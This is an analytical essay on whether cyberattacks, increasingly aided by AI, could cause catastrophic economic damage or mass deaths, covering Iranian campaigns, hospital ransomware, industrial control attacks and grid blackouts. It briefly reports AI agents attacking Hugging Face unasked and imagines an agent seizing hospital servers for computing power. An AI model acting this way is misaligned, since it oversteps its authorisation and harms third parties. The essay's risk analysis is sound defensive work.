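| June 2022 | Khuzestan steel mill | Molten steel spilled and started a fire |
| December 2023 | Petrol stations again | About 70% disabled |
| June 2025 | Bank Sepah | Data reportedly erased, cash machines out of service |
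| June 2025 | Nobitex, a cryptocurrency exchange | $90 million sent to addresses that nobody can withdraw from |

These attacks are the best counterexample to Maschmeyer's argument. The hackers checked the steel mill's cameras to make sure the floor was clear before they caused the spill. They hit the petrol stations again after Iran had spent two years with the chance to improve its defences, and they claimed they could have disabled every station but chose not to. The attacks in June 2025 came days after Israel began bombing Iran, so the hackers could apparently strike when they wanted. However, they seem to have spent years getting access to their targets, and the damage was still far below $100 billion.

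Bahrami and colleagues also say that AI makes this kind of campaign sustainable, because people couldn't keep track of so many hacked systems at once. Their evidence is indirect. They cite an Israeli language model that processes Arabic intelligence and AI systems that choose targets for airstrikes, but neither shows that AI helped the hackers keep their access to the systems of Iran's petrol stations. In assessing the campaign, they find no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. The hackers seem to have overcome many of the technical difficulties without gaining much political benefit.

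In the 2026 war with Iran, Lawson judged cyberattacks to be the least effective of Iran's responses, which fits both Gartzke and Maschmeyer. This is limited evidence, though, because Iran is the weaker side, which Gartzke would expect to gain least, and Lawson was writing while the war was still going on. Governments also often keep their hacking secret, so a successful operation might not become public for years.

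The raid on Venezuela in January 2026 is a better example of what Gartzke thought cyberattacks were good for. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived, which was enough because the soldiers were there to take advantage of it. Bahrami and colleagues count the blackout as a cyber operation that worked when the soldiers needed it.

None of these conflicts was fought directly between two leading powers. Most of the operations took place before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They are good evidence of what limited human hackers, but much weaker evidence of what would limit hackers with the best AI models of late 2026.

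### Which limits does AI relax?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the limits on cyberwar come from people rather than computers. Hackers can develop only so many exploits and run only so many operations at once, and AI could do much more of both. They acknowledge that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign. Two of them work at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and two at Cisco, which sells security products, so these four have some commercial interest in the paper's conclusion.

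RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), by Tom Johansmeyer, takes the opposite view. He thinks people are exaggerating the threat of AI attacks as they exaggerated cyberwar, and notes that the warnings often depend on words like "could" and "may". His criticism was reasonable in early 2025, but the 2026 tests have made parts of it out of date.

Effort, time and control are mainly technical limits, which depend on what an attacker can do. Other limits are strategic and depend on what the attacker wants and fears. Secrecy is partly technical and partly strategic, since attackers need it to get into a system but have to give some of it up to make a threat.

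AI has reduced the effort of an attack more than it has eased the other limits. Healey (2026) reports in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that Mythos Preview produced eight different exploits from known flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000. Models can also carry out other parts of an attack. In a test on a university network of about 8,000 machines, a system of AI agents placed second against ten security professionals. According to an Anthropic report that Bahrami and colleagues cite, Chinese hackers used Claude at almost every stage of a nine-month spying campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

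Besides exploits, Stuxnet's makers needed to know exactly how the centrifuges worked, and they tested the worm on real equipment. AI can explain a manual or suggest a test, but it can't supply the centrifuges to run the test on. A simulation may replace some of this testing, but only if the attacker knows enough about the plant to make it accurate.

Even so, the experts Wilson spoke to think the biggest change so far in the balance between hackers and defenders is in operational technology, where attacks used to take rare expertise and months of expensive planning. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, which sells protection for industrial systems, told Wilson that the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He thinks AI leaders' worst cases distract from attacks that states and criminals are already using AI to improve. Lee believes defenders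 could win but doesn't expect them to. This pessimism is good for his business, but he also plays down the most dramatic scenarios, which a salesman wouldn't usually do.

AI also saves attackers time. Healey writes that the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from 10 months to 3 hours in five years. Organisations need 243 days on average to patch. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the danger, because the 3 hours is the time to the first attack on anyone in the world, while the 243 days is an average across all organisations. Most organisations won't be the first victim, but they clearly have much less time to patch than they used to.

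Bahrami and colleagues go further and argue that an AI might disable systems faster than staff can restore them, which would undermine Gartzke's premise that digital damage is temporary. If attackers disable 50 systems a day and staff can restore only 40, the number out of service grows by 10 a day and reaches 300 after 30 days. Human attackers usually strike once or a few times, so the victims catch up. Victims might not catch up if an AI kept finding new ways in, and it could also have secretly corrupted the backups beforehand. Bahrami and colleagues think an AI could keep a power grid down for weeks this way, even if most of the equipment was undamaged.

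This account explains well how cyber damage could become lasting, but the attackers probably couldn't keep up the same pace. Staff would disconnect systems, run some of them by hand and fix the flaws the attackers had used, so each day's attack should get harder. AI can help with the repairs too. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 68%. Bahrami and colleagues accept that somebody still has to measure the speeds of attack and repair for real infrastructure. Until then, nobody knows whether attackers could stay ahead for a day or a month.

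AI's effect on control is harder to judge. An AI that adapts to each network could, in principle, make a large and fast attack more precise. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether this would break Maschmeyer's trilemma or only make the trade-offs less severe. But an attacker who hands an operation to AI agents has to trust them to do only what they are asked, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face though nobody had asked them to. AI might therefore leave the attacker with less control over the operation as a whole, even if it makes the malware easier to control.

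Bahrami and colleagues think AI could also solve the problem that making a threat gives away the attacker's secrets. An attacker that can always produce new exploits can reveal one as proof and still threaten to use others. Gartzke had already noted that strong countries were better able to "reveal and replace" a capability, and AI would make this easier. But the victim would have to believe that the attacker could get into the same systems again after the warning. Defenders can also use AI to look for the remaining flaws, which may shrink the supply of new exploits.

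Long-term secrecy hardly matters for some attacks. Healey, a scholar at Columbia University who has worked on cybersecurity at the White House, distinguishes attacks that rely on deception from attacks that rely on widespread vulnerability. Spies need deception because they have to stay hidden for months, while an attacker who wants to hit as many machines as possible mainly needs a flaw that many of them share. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected nearly all the vulnerable machines on the internet in less than ten minutes. It carried no destructive payload, but it flooded networks with traffic, and the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week.

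Worms like this became rarer after Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months and retrained 8,500 employees to write safer software. Healey expects AI to bring back that kind of insecurity for some years, because it finds flaws much faster than companies can fix them. He thinks the worst period could end once people have fixed or replaced the old software. He also agrees with Lindsay and Maschmeyer that long, complex operations against determined defenders will remain difficult even with AI.

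Healey's forecast is the most convincing of these because he doesn't expect AI to help every kind of attack equally. It is less useful for estimating losses. He cites Johansmeyer's estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses from 1999 to 2004, but the figures are probably far too high. If they are ten times too high, the total is about $25 billion over six years, which would mean many expensive incidents but no catastrophe. A return to those conditions would do more damage today, since hospitals, shops and factories depend much more on computers than they did in 2003. Healey also warns that AI-based protection will often miss industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers.

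The weak political payoff of cyberattacks is the limit that AI does least to remove. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks have failed to coerce governments because their effects were unreliable and temporary, so coercion should start to work once AI fixes those problems. This is the weakest part of their case, because bombing has been both reliable and lasting and has still often failed to make governments give in. AI could make cyberattacks more powerful without giving governments a good reason to use them. The main exception is a government already planning an invasion, which could benefit from even a short disruption.

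AI could increase the fear of retaliation. If it made a cyberattack as destructive as an air raid, the victim would have a stronger reason to respond with an air raid. AI might help the attacker hide its identity, but a government that did $100 billion in damage would be taking an enormous risk by counting on never being identified. A worm that spreads through common software could also cross borders and infect the attacker's own computers.

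### Do the limits apply to other attackers?

The strategic limits apply mainly to governments. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each limit restrains four kinds of attacker in late 2026.

| Attacker | Lack of skill and staff | Need for control | Lack of political payoff | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Criminal gang | Moderate, weakening | Moderate | None | Moderate |
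| Lone attacker | Strong, weakening | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| AI agent that nobody ordered to attack | Depends on the model | Unknown | None | Probably weak |

Criminals want money, so they don't care whether an attack changes the balance of power. But they need victims who can pay, and they don't want a military pursuing them. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped WannaCry, told Wilson that most attackers won't spend time and money on zero-days if they can get in for free with phishing, or tricking people into giving away their passwords. He says phishing is also what they mostly use AI for, at least for now. A gang therefore has little reason to cause a catastrophe deliberately, though it could cause one by mistake. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline for a ransom caused a fuel shortage it didn't want.

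Gartzke expects terrorists to gain little from cyberattacks because a power cut makes people angry rather than terrified. That seems right for terrorists who want publicity or a change of policy, but it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to destroy things, or to someone who releases a worm to see what happens.

His example of the driver at the crossing shows why the number of capable people matters. Very few drivers want to kill pedestrians, but some do, such as the man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016 and killed 86 people. Streets are still fairly safe because such people are rare and each can hurt only the people nearby, whereas a worm can reach millions of machines. If one in a thousand of the 2,500 to 25,000 hackers in Halstead and Righetti's hypothetical case wanted to cause mass destruction, that would be roughly two to 25 people.

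AI agents are the hardest case for these theories, which all assume a human attacker. An agent has no country for the victim to retaliate against, and the threat of being shut down by its developer afterwards may not deter it. Gartzke's question about what the attacker would gain is still useful. An agent that took over hospital servers because it needed more computing power could do widespread damage as a side effect, without any political or military motive.

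## Can a cyberattack kill large numbers of people?

Cyberattacks have probably killed dozens of hospital patients, a few at a time, by delaying their care. Nobody has shown that a single attack killed a large number of people. Accidents at chemical plants and dams have killed thousands, so an attack could in principle do the same, but the attacker would have to defeat several separate safeguards at the same place. AI has made industrial equipment easier to reach and understand, but there is much less evidence that it can get past those safeguards.

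### Deaths in hospitals

The best evidence comes from American hospitals. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, measured how ransomware affected patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Their list of attacks from 2016 to 2021 includes 74 that hit a total of 163 hospitals.

Hospitals often send ambulances elsewhere during an attack, so the patients who arrive that week differ from the usual ones. The team therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, and compared them with patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. People who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, which would bias this comparison. To correct for that, the team made the same comparison at similar hospitals that were not attacked, and took the difference between the two results as the effect of the ransomware.

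Among patients already in a hospital when it was attacked, the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points from a base of about 3.7%, an increase of about a third. The rise was 1.40 points when Neprash and colleagues instead compared against hospitals that ransomware would hit at least five weeks later. Both figures have standard errors of about 0.45 points, so the true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

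There is also some reason to doubt that the attacks shortened many lives by much. The working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a rise of only 0.77 points against the first comparison group, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. It also found no similar rise in deaths counted up to 30 days after discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. But the rise was larger, 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks that reportedly forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks were killing people.

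The team had earlier estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in those six years, according to Paubox, an email security company. The total is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans.

Krebs on Security (2019) described an older Vanderbilt University study that linked data breaches to higher death rates among heart patients for months or years afterwards. The researchers blamed the security measures that hospitals introduced after a breach, which can slow doctors down. The study is weaker evidence about attacks because the official breach records it used also cover accidents such as misplaced laptops.

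Investigators can rarely tie a particular death to a cyberattack. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. They also couldn't match patients' blood for transfusions, so they used O-type blood, which is safe for everyone, in such quantities that they contributed to a national shortage. A year later, one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal (2025) reported that this was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed such a link, but the delay was one of several contributing factors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death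 Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*.

People often cite an earlier case as the first death from ransomware. In September 2020 an attack closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's University Hospital, and an ambulance took a seriously ill 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away. She died, and German prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide but couldn't establish that the delay had caused her death.

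### Attacks that reached physical equipment

Few hackers have damaged machinery. Besides Stuxnet and the fire at Iran's Khuzestan steel mill, the main example is an attack on a German steel mill. The German government's information security office reported in 2014 that hackers had moved from the mill's office network into its production systems. Parts of the control system failed, workers couldn't shut down a blast furnace properly, and the mill suffered massive damage. The office reported no injuries. It never named the mill, so outsiders can't check what prevented a worse accident or whether the hackers meant to damage the furnace.

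Triton, the malware that hackers installed at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, did no such damage but is more alarming. It targeted the plant's safety system, a separate set of computers that shuts down the process if, for example, the pressure gets too high. If Triton had disabled that system, an equipment fault or a second attack on the ordinary controls could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

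The safety controllers detect errors by comparing the results of several processors. Triton caused a mismatch, so the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked Triton's changes, but staff had left it in the position that allows them. The plant escaped harm because one safeguard worked and because the hackers made a mistake, which they might have avoided with more practice. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute for the attack.

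The February 2021 incident at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack. The local sheriff said that an intruder had taken control of a plant computer and raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in small amounts to make water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said that the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other sensors would have raised the alarm first. Two years later, the former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The incident is therefore better evidence of how a water plant catches a dangerous setting than of what hackers can do.

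### What would have to go wrong for many people to die?

Accidents give an idea of how many people each kind of attack could kill. None of those in the table involved hacking.

| Route | Accident | What limits a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | Bhopal, India, 1984: thousands of deaths | Separate safety systems, mechanical relief valves, differences between plants |
| Contaminated water | Milwaukee, 1993: about 400,000 people ill, more than 50 deaths | Limited stocks of chemicals, dilution, hours of storage, laboratory tests |
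| Dam | Banqiao, China, 1975: tens of thousands of deaths | Gates with limited flow, manual controls, a wall that software can't break |
| Transport | Überlingen, Germany, 2002: 71 deaths in a mid-air collision | Pilots and drivers, collision warnings on board, signals that default to "stop" |
| Medical devices | Therac-25 radiation machines, 1985 to 1987: at least three deaths | Staff at the bedside, limits built into the hardware, many different models |

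A chemical release is the most plausible way for hackers to kill thousands. Many plants hold enough toxic gas to do it, and people live near some of them. But a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of any computer command, and other equipment can burn or neutralise the gas that escapes. An attacker would need to know how these safeguards work at a particular plant, and that knowledge would be of limited use at another. The safeguards' main weakness is poor maintenance. At Bhopal, several safety devices were switched off or out of order on the night of the leak.

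Water is harder to turn into a weapon than the Oldsmar story suggests. A plant can only add the chemicals it has in stock, as fast as its pumps allow, and a large overdose of lye would make the water unpleasant to drink. A hidden treatment failure is a slower danger. Milwaukee's treatment plant failed to remove a parasite, and officials didn't realise until a large part of the population was ill. Most of those who died had weakened immune systems. Regular laboratory tests, which don't depend on the control system, are the main protection against such failures.

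If a computer controls a dam's gates, hackers can open them, which could drown people downstream, but the dam would still stand. The Banqiao dam, by contrast, collapsed under extraordinary rain from a typhoon. In 2013 an Iranian hacker got into the controls of a small dam in Rye Brook, New York, but couldn't have opened its gate because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

Transport systems can usually respond safely to a computer failure by stopping. The nationwide halt to departures during the November 2026 outages stranded passengers but did not hurt them. Cars are the exception that deserves most attention. Hundreds of thousands of them can run the same software, so they lack the protection that differences between sites provide elsewhere. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep from miles away, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Nobody has demonstrated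 such an attack on thousands of moving cars at once.

Medical devices are poor targets for mass murder, since an attacker would usually have to reach many models in many hospitals. About 465,000 Americans had pacemakers that needed a security update in 2017, but an attacker would have had to be close to each patient. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine is a warning for every row of the table. Its maker had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier machines and relied on software to prevent overdoses, so nothing else stopped the beam when the software failed.

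### The attacks on water utilities in 2026

Hackers tested some of these barriers during the war with Iran. In late July 2026 they attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days, and by 4 August they had hit systems in 12 states, according to KPRC AM 950's *Water Systems In Five More States Hit By Cyberattacks* (2026). They targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Others told customers to boil their water, according to Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026).

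Braham, a town of about 1,700 residents, was among the worst hit. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that a pump at the town's treatment plant stopped, crews took the plant offline, and residents used water from a storage tank. Most of the Minnesota utilities ran their equipment by hand and reported no harm to water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. A leaked assessment tied the attacks to Iranian-affiliated hackers, but TechRadar noted that no federal agency had formally blamed anyone at the time.

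The attacks needed little skill. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the targets were "very low-hanging fruit", small utilities whose controllers were open to the internet and still had default passwords. Hackers had disrupted a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in much the same way in 2023.

These attacks weaken the common argument that differences between sites prevent attacks on many of them at once. The FBI had seen the activity on only two models of controller, both made by Rockwell Automation, but attacks on those two models disrupted utilities in at least seven states. The argument still holds for more precise attacks, because locking operators out works the same way everywhere, while making a treatment plant poison people would require knowledge of that plant.

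An official warning from 22 July, shortly before the Minnesota attacks, describes more dangerous attacks in which Iranian hackers altered the programs on some controllers, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Manual control protects people only if someone notices that the automatic controls have failed. Stuxnet also hid its effects from operators, but it took years of preparation. If hackers can now do this at ordinary utilities, safety depends more on instruments and tests that the hacked controller can't affect.

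Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly caused a four-day shutdown at a power plant in Britain. The shutdown had no effect on the country's wider power supply, according to a Telegraph report cited in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026).

AI may have helped with the July attacks on Rockwell's industrial controllers, but default passwords are enough to explain them. On 19 August, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written exploit scripts against industrial controllers, and called this "not a theoretical risk" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). But that warning concerned controllers made by Siemens, and it described hackers who were still scouting targets and developing tools.

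In a better-documented case, an intruder who broke into several government organisations in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026 used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. According to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), the intruder also used commercial AI tools to identify and target an industrial control environment.

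### What have tests of AI on industrial systems found?

Researchers have tested AI at several stages of an attack, and success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It gave the models information about the targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower-scoring ones lacked ability or refused to help.

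Of the tested models that anyone can download, the best succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. This result matters most for the number of potential attackers. Frenos used a simple setup, so a determined attacker might do better. But the models didn't have to carry out their plans, and a plan that looks right on paper can fail on real equipment.

In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment, and the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they started from a break-in at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can carry out an industrial attack without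 the specialists it used to require. Causing a fatal accident would still take much more than moving a machine, because the attacker would also have to push a process past its limits and defeat any safeguards.

Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to work on another model from the same maker. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they succeeded, but that the process ended by permanently disabling the device. This would have stopped an attacker who wanted a precise effect, but an attacker who only wanted to break controllers could have done so for a few hundred dollars.

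Progress has been fast. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated seven-step industrial attack. Even the newest completed fewer than two steps on average. The institute also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Across the two tests, each tenfold increase in computing power per attempt improved results by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. Booz Allen's results eight months later look far better, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed.

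Frenos, Booz Allen and Forescout all sell security services, so they benefit from frightening results. Their tests also concentrate on breaking in and taking control, but the barriers that matter most for preventing deaths come later. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) identifies knowledge of the plant as the main obstacle. The security company Kaspersky expects that obstacle to shrink because industrial firms are using public AI models to solve their technical problems. AI could well supply much of this knowledge, but it can't physically keep a relief valve from opening. A useful next test would measure how often AI agents can cause a simulated accident at a plant with working safety systems.

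### Many small harms or one large one

Deaths from cyberattacks could rise a great deal without any single attack being catastrophic. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) found that ransomware attacks on American health care organisations grew from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021, and that almost half of the attacks in that period disrupted care. The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is about ten a year. If AI allowed criminals to attack ten times as many hospitals, the toll might reach 100 a year among the same group of patients. That would be a serious public health problem, but each attack would kill too few people to meet even California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

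The 163 hospitals in the study were about 4% of those in the United States. If one attack hit every US hospital at once and did as much harm at each as in the study, about 25 times as many Medicare patients would die, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700. No attacker has come close to this, but the faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted many hospitals on the same morning. A shared supplier could therefore make such an attack possible, and the attacker would not need to know anything about valves or chemicals.

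The toll of such an attack could be much higher than this rough figure. In the study, nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. A nationwide attack would leave no unaffected hospital nearby. On the other hand, staff would cancel routine operations to free up beds, and a one-day computer outage would probably kill fewer patients than one lasting weeks. Few of the victims would be identifiable, and researchers would probably find most of the deaths months later, as excess deaths in hospital records.

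## What would it take to black out much of a country?

A long blackout would hit every hospital in a region at once, along with everything else that runs on electricity. Attackers would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage, according to Matthew van der Merwe's report for GovAI. Hackers have never caused a blackout even a thousandth of that size. Van der Merwe found no single technical barrier to a blackout that large. He thinks the hard part is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, work that teams of AI agents might take over.

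### How large would the blackout have to be?

Van der Merwe's estimate implies that each day without power costs about $143 per person, or about 60% of the roughly $240 per person that the US economy normally produces in a day. That seems plausible, since some work continues without electricity and people make up some of the rest later.

An older scenario, written in 2015 by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, has a much higher cost. In it, hackers disable 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and costs $243 billion over about four days, according to Fortune (2015). That is about $650 per person per day, more than the economy produces per person in a day, so it must include losses beyond the output missed during the blackout. If Lloyd's is right,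 a blackout several times smaller than van der Merwe's would be enough, but it would still be far larger than any that hackers have caused.

The size of a blackout is the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they go without it. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would come to 16.8 billion person-hours. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The first figure is about 12,000 times the second.

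| Blackout | Who lost power | For how long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Up to 1.35 million customer-hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 (cyberattack) | About a fifth of the city | About an hour | Roughly 600,000 person-hours |
| United States and Canada, 2003 (accident) | 50 million people | Up to two days for most | Up to about 2.4 billion person-hours |
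| $100 billion scenario | 100 million people | A week | 16.8 billion person-hours |

One customer account, whether for a household or a business, can serve several people. Some papers, such as *Modelling of the Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure as Cyber Physical Power Systems* (2023), mistakenly say the Ukrainian attack affected 225,000 people rather than 225,000 customers. With 2.5 people per customer, the ratio falls to about 5,000. But many customers got their power back in well under six hours, which raises the ratio again. Van der Merwe's own description, four orders of magnitude, is about right.

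A worm would have to do only about ten times as much damage as NotPetya to reach $100 billion, so the record of past attacks is much more reassuring about power grids than about worms. The 2003 blackout is less reassuring, because the grid failed on about a seventh of the required scale without an attack.

### What have attacks on power systems done?

According to TechCentral, the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian utilities caused the first known power cut from a cyberattack. Staff restored power by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, but the utilities needed months to fully repair their control systems.

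The attack on Kyiv a year later used malware called Industroyer, which its makers had written without a specific target in mind. When researchers tested it on several kinds of equipment, it worked on some and failed on others because of programming errors (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). A later version had its targets written into the code, so attackers would have had to change it before using it on anything else. AI could help attackers find programming errors and adapt their code to each target, but they would still need something to test it on, as Stuxnet's makers did.

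Russia also timed a cyberattack on Ukraine's power system to coincide with a mass missile strike in October 2022 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The attack is weak evidence of what hackers could do alone, because missiles were damaging the same grid.

None of these attacks is known to have destroyed a large generator. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test called Aurora that it was possible. They sent commands to a 27-ton diesel generator, which shook, smoked and broke down within minutes. Electricity Forum's *US power plants vulnerable to cyberattack* reports that after federal researchers found that hackers could destroy generators, analysts warned that a coordinated attack could do as much harm as scores of hurricanes. Aurora is poor evidence that an attack could do that much harm, because the researchers targeted a single generator, knew exactly how it worked and faced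 no defenders.

The most informative recent case is the attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, which came during snowstorms and low temperatures. Hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national team that investigates cyberattacks, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

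Nobody lost electricity or heat. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the large heating plant, security software blocked malware meant to erase the plant's data. Investigators found signs of intruders there as early as March, though they couldn't confirm that these were the same people. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on another plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers shut down a steam turbine, but the operators responded quickly and the heating stayed on.

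According to CERT Polska, Poland's grid would have remained stable even if the hackers had stopped all 30 farms from generating. The attack shows that hackers can reach dozens of energy sites in a day, but these sites were too small, even combined, for their loss to cause a national blackout.

The blackout during the American raid on Caracas in January 2026 is harder to interpret. *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) reports that, according to unnamed American officials, a cyber operation cut power to most of the city for only a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the raid had no power for three days. *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield) cites photographs and videos that show serious physical damage to at least three substations. But power returned at several substations within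 two hours, which one expert told Axios would not have happened if the Americans had bombed them. Hackers may have caused the short outage, while weapons caused the long one. If so, the outage caused by the cyberattack was too brief to do much economic damage.

### Two ways to keep the power off

The first of van der Merwe's two routes is to damage equipment that is hard to replace. Large transformers, which change voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, are a common worry because replacing one can take years, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). But utilities keep some spares and can often route power around a damaged site. To keep 100 million people without power, attackers would have to break a lot of equipment, at sites that differ and have devices that disconnect machines before they fail.

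The second route is to trigger a cascading failure and then sustain the blackout. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If enough power stations or lines go offline together, others become overloaded and disconnect automatically, which puts more strain on the rest. Attackers who understood the grid well could therefore black out far more of it than they had hacked.

Sustaining the blackout is harder, because equipment that disconnects itself in time usually survives. In April 2025, a cascading failure that didn't involve hackers cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds, and almost everyone had it back by the next morning. American utilities also get regular practice at recovery, since weather causes most of the country's large grid disruptions, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021).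 They have much less practice at restarting a whole region while someone interferes, but the attackers would have to keep interfering for a week while the country's engineers looked for them. Bahrami and colleagues think AI could enable attackers to disrupt the grid faster than engineers can restore it.

*Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) also considers an attack on this scale extremely difficult, and notes that real blackouts from cyberattacks have been milder and easier to fix than people feared. But experts disagree about which threats to the grid matter most. A Carnegie Mellon University team surveyed 18 specialists and traced their disagreements to inconsistent models of how attacks would work. Van der Merwe's range of dozens to hundreds of targets is wide, and a different model of the grid could change it.

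### Could teams of AI agents do the coordinating?

To attack many sites, the attackers need people who can break into networks, people who understand the equipment at each site, and people who know how the whole grid will react. They also have to stay hidden at every site until the last one is ready. If they need access to 60 sites, and the defenders at each independently have a 5% chance of noticing them in any month, the chance that nobody notices for a month is 0.95^60, or about 5%. One discovery need not end the operation, but it can lead to a warning that prompts every other utility to look for the same intruders.

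AI could help attackers with both problems. It can supply more workers, and if they work faster, the attackers spend less time inside networks where someone might find them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), like Bahrami and colleagues, argues that AI is easing the shortage of skilled people that has limited attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI programs could coordinate attacks on many targets at once.

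The evidence for this grew stronger during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but couldn't yet carry them out autonomously. In November, the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed agents that carry out several stages with minimal human input as an emerging trend. By then, a group of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI agents had moved industrial equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory, and a Chinese-linked group had used AI to attack many organisations within days.

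These results cover most of the abilities that a grid attack would need, but nobody has publicly shown them working together. None of these agents had to black out a region or keep it dark. If an attacker uses many copies of one model, the copies may leave similar traces, so defenders who find one could learn how to find the rest.

AI agents will probably be able to do much of the work of an attack before they can judge how a damaged grid will behave. That would help a second-tier state with a few good power engineers more than it would help a lone hacker without that expertise. A useful test would put a team of agents against several different simulated utilities at once, with human defenders and a repair crew, and measure how many hours of blackout the agents caused.

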